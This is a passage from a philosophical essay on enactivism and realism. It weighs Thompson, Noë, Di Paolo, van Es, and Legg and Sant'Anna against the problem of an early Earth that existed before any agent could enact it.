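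Noë and Thompson are probably right that their disagreement has become small, but more of the change is in Thompson's position than it appears. He distinguishes an ontological reading of "bringing forth a world", which concerns horizons of meaning, from an ontic one, which concerns the bodies, habits and niches that organisms and their surroundings shape together. Neither reading requires an agent to have been present when the Earth formed. Noë concedes that to act is to alter the world, and so to make it. This concession fits the ontic reading, and nobody can now alter what happened before there was life.

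### Many worlds, and what resists them

In *F/acts* (2023), Di Paolo tries to keep the strong claim. His thesis is about what exists, not only about knowledge. He accepts a plurality of worlds but denies that this makes him an antirealist. In a passage quoted by Thompson, he says that "a world is produced through the material consequences of meaningful engagements". Footnotes2Plato's *Ontologizing Enactivism* (2026), which introduces a discussion of the article, explains that he distinguishes three ways agents and worlds engage with each other: interaction, transaction and constitution. He treats constitution as the default, so agent and world are not already complete before they engage.

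Resistance keeps this from being idealism. "We cannot bring forth just any world", Di Paolo writes, because the world's resistance organises what agents do and experience. A stream, for example, can wash away a dam made of sand. If agents also enact whatever resists them, it is hard to see why it should ever frustrate them all. If they don't, then something exists that no agent enacted, and it seems to be the same thing for every agent that encounters it. Di Paolo calls the foundations of such a universe "groundless grounds", which suggests that each thing depends on others and there is no ultimate foundation. That may be true of a language or an ecosystem, but it is much harder to believe of a planet that existed before its first agent.

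According to the same discussion, Di Paolo also holds that every attempt to represent something alters both the knower and the world. One method of dating a zircon does alter it slightly, because an ion beam leaves a pit a few hundredths of a millimetre wide, but the beam doesn't change the crystal's age.

Van Es (2023), in *Reconceiving the perceptual mind-world relation for enactivism*, would not place enactivism anywhere on a scale between realism, where people perceive the objective world as it is, and idealism, where they perceive only what they have constructed inside. Van Es argues that the scale depends on treating mind and world as separate things, whereas a mind is a relation between an organism and its environment. This is a good reason not to describe perception as more or less accurate copying, but it doesn't help with the early Earth, before anything could perceive. If a mind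 is a relation between two things, we can still ask whether one of them existed before the other.

Legg and Sant'Anna (2025), in *Pragmatic Realism*, take the realist side of Crippen's dilemma, but they draw on a different pragmatist, Charles Peirce. They object to Karim Zahidi's proposal that a subject's world consists of the things the subject can successfully manipulate, because it can't ensure that many subjects inhabit the same world, as science needs. The proposal also fits the distant past badly, since a geologist can handle a zircon but not the molten rock it came from. They prefer to start from inquiry, as Peirce did. Peirce distinguished existence from reality. A thing exists if it acts on other things and is acted on by them, and it is real if it is as it is whatever any particular person thinks about it.

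Their view allows that people and other animals investigate the world in very different ways, but it holds that there is one truth for all of them. It has its own difficulty with the early Earth, because Peirce explained truth as what inquirers would agree on if they investigated far enough. A given spot on the young Earth presumably had a definite temperature on a given afternoon, but that temperature may have left no trace that any inquiry could find. Even so, theirs is the most useful of the recent replies. It lets enactivists say why activity matters to knowledge without making the thing known depend on the activity, and it openly gives up the idea that each species has its own reality.

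Enactivists' own account of life gives them a reason to accept surroundings that nobody enacted. They hold that a living thing is precarious and has to keep taking in matter and energy. The first cell must have formed from molecules that chemistry had already produced, and it lived on energy that it hadn't supplied. In one sense its environment came into being when it did, because those molecules became food when the cell began to live on them, but the molecules themselves already existed.
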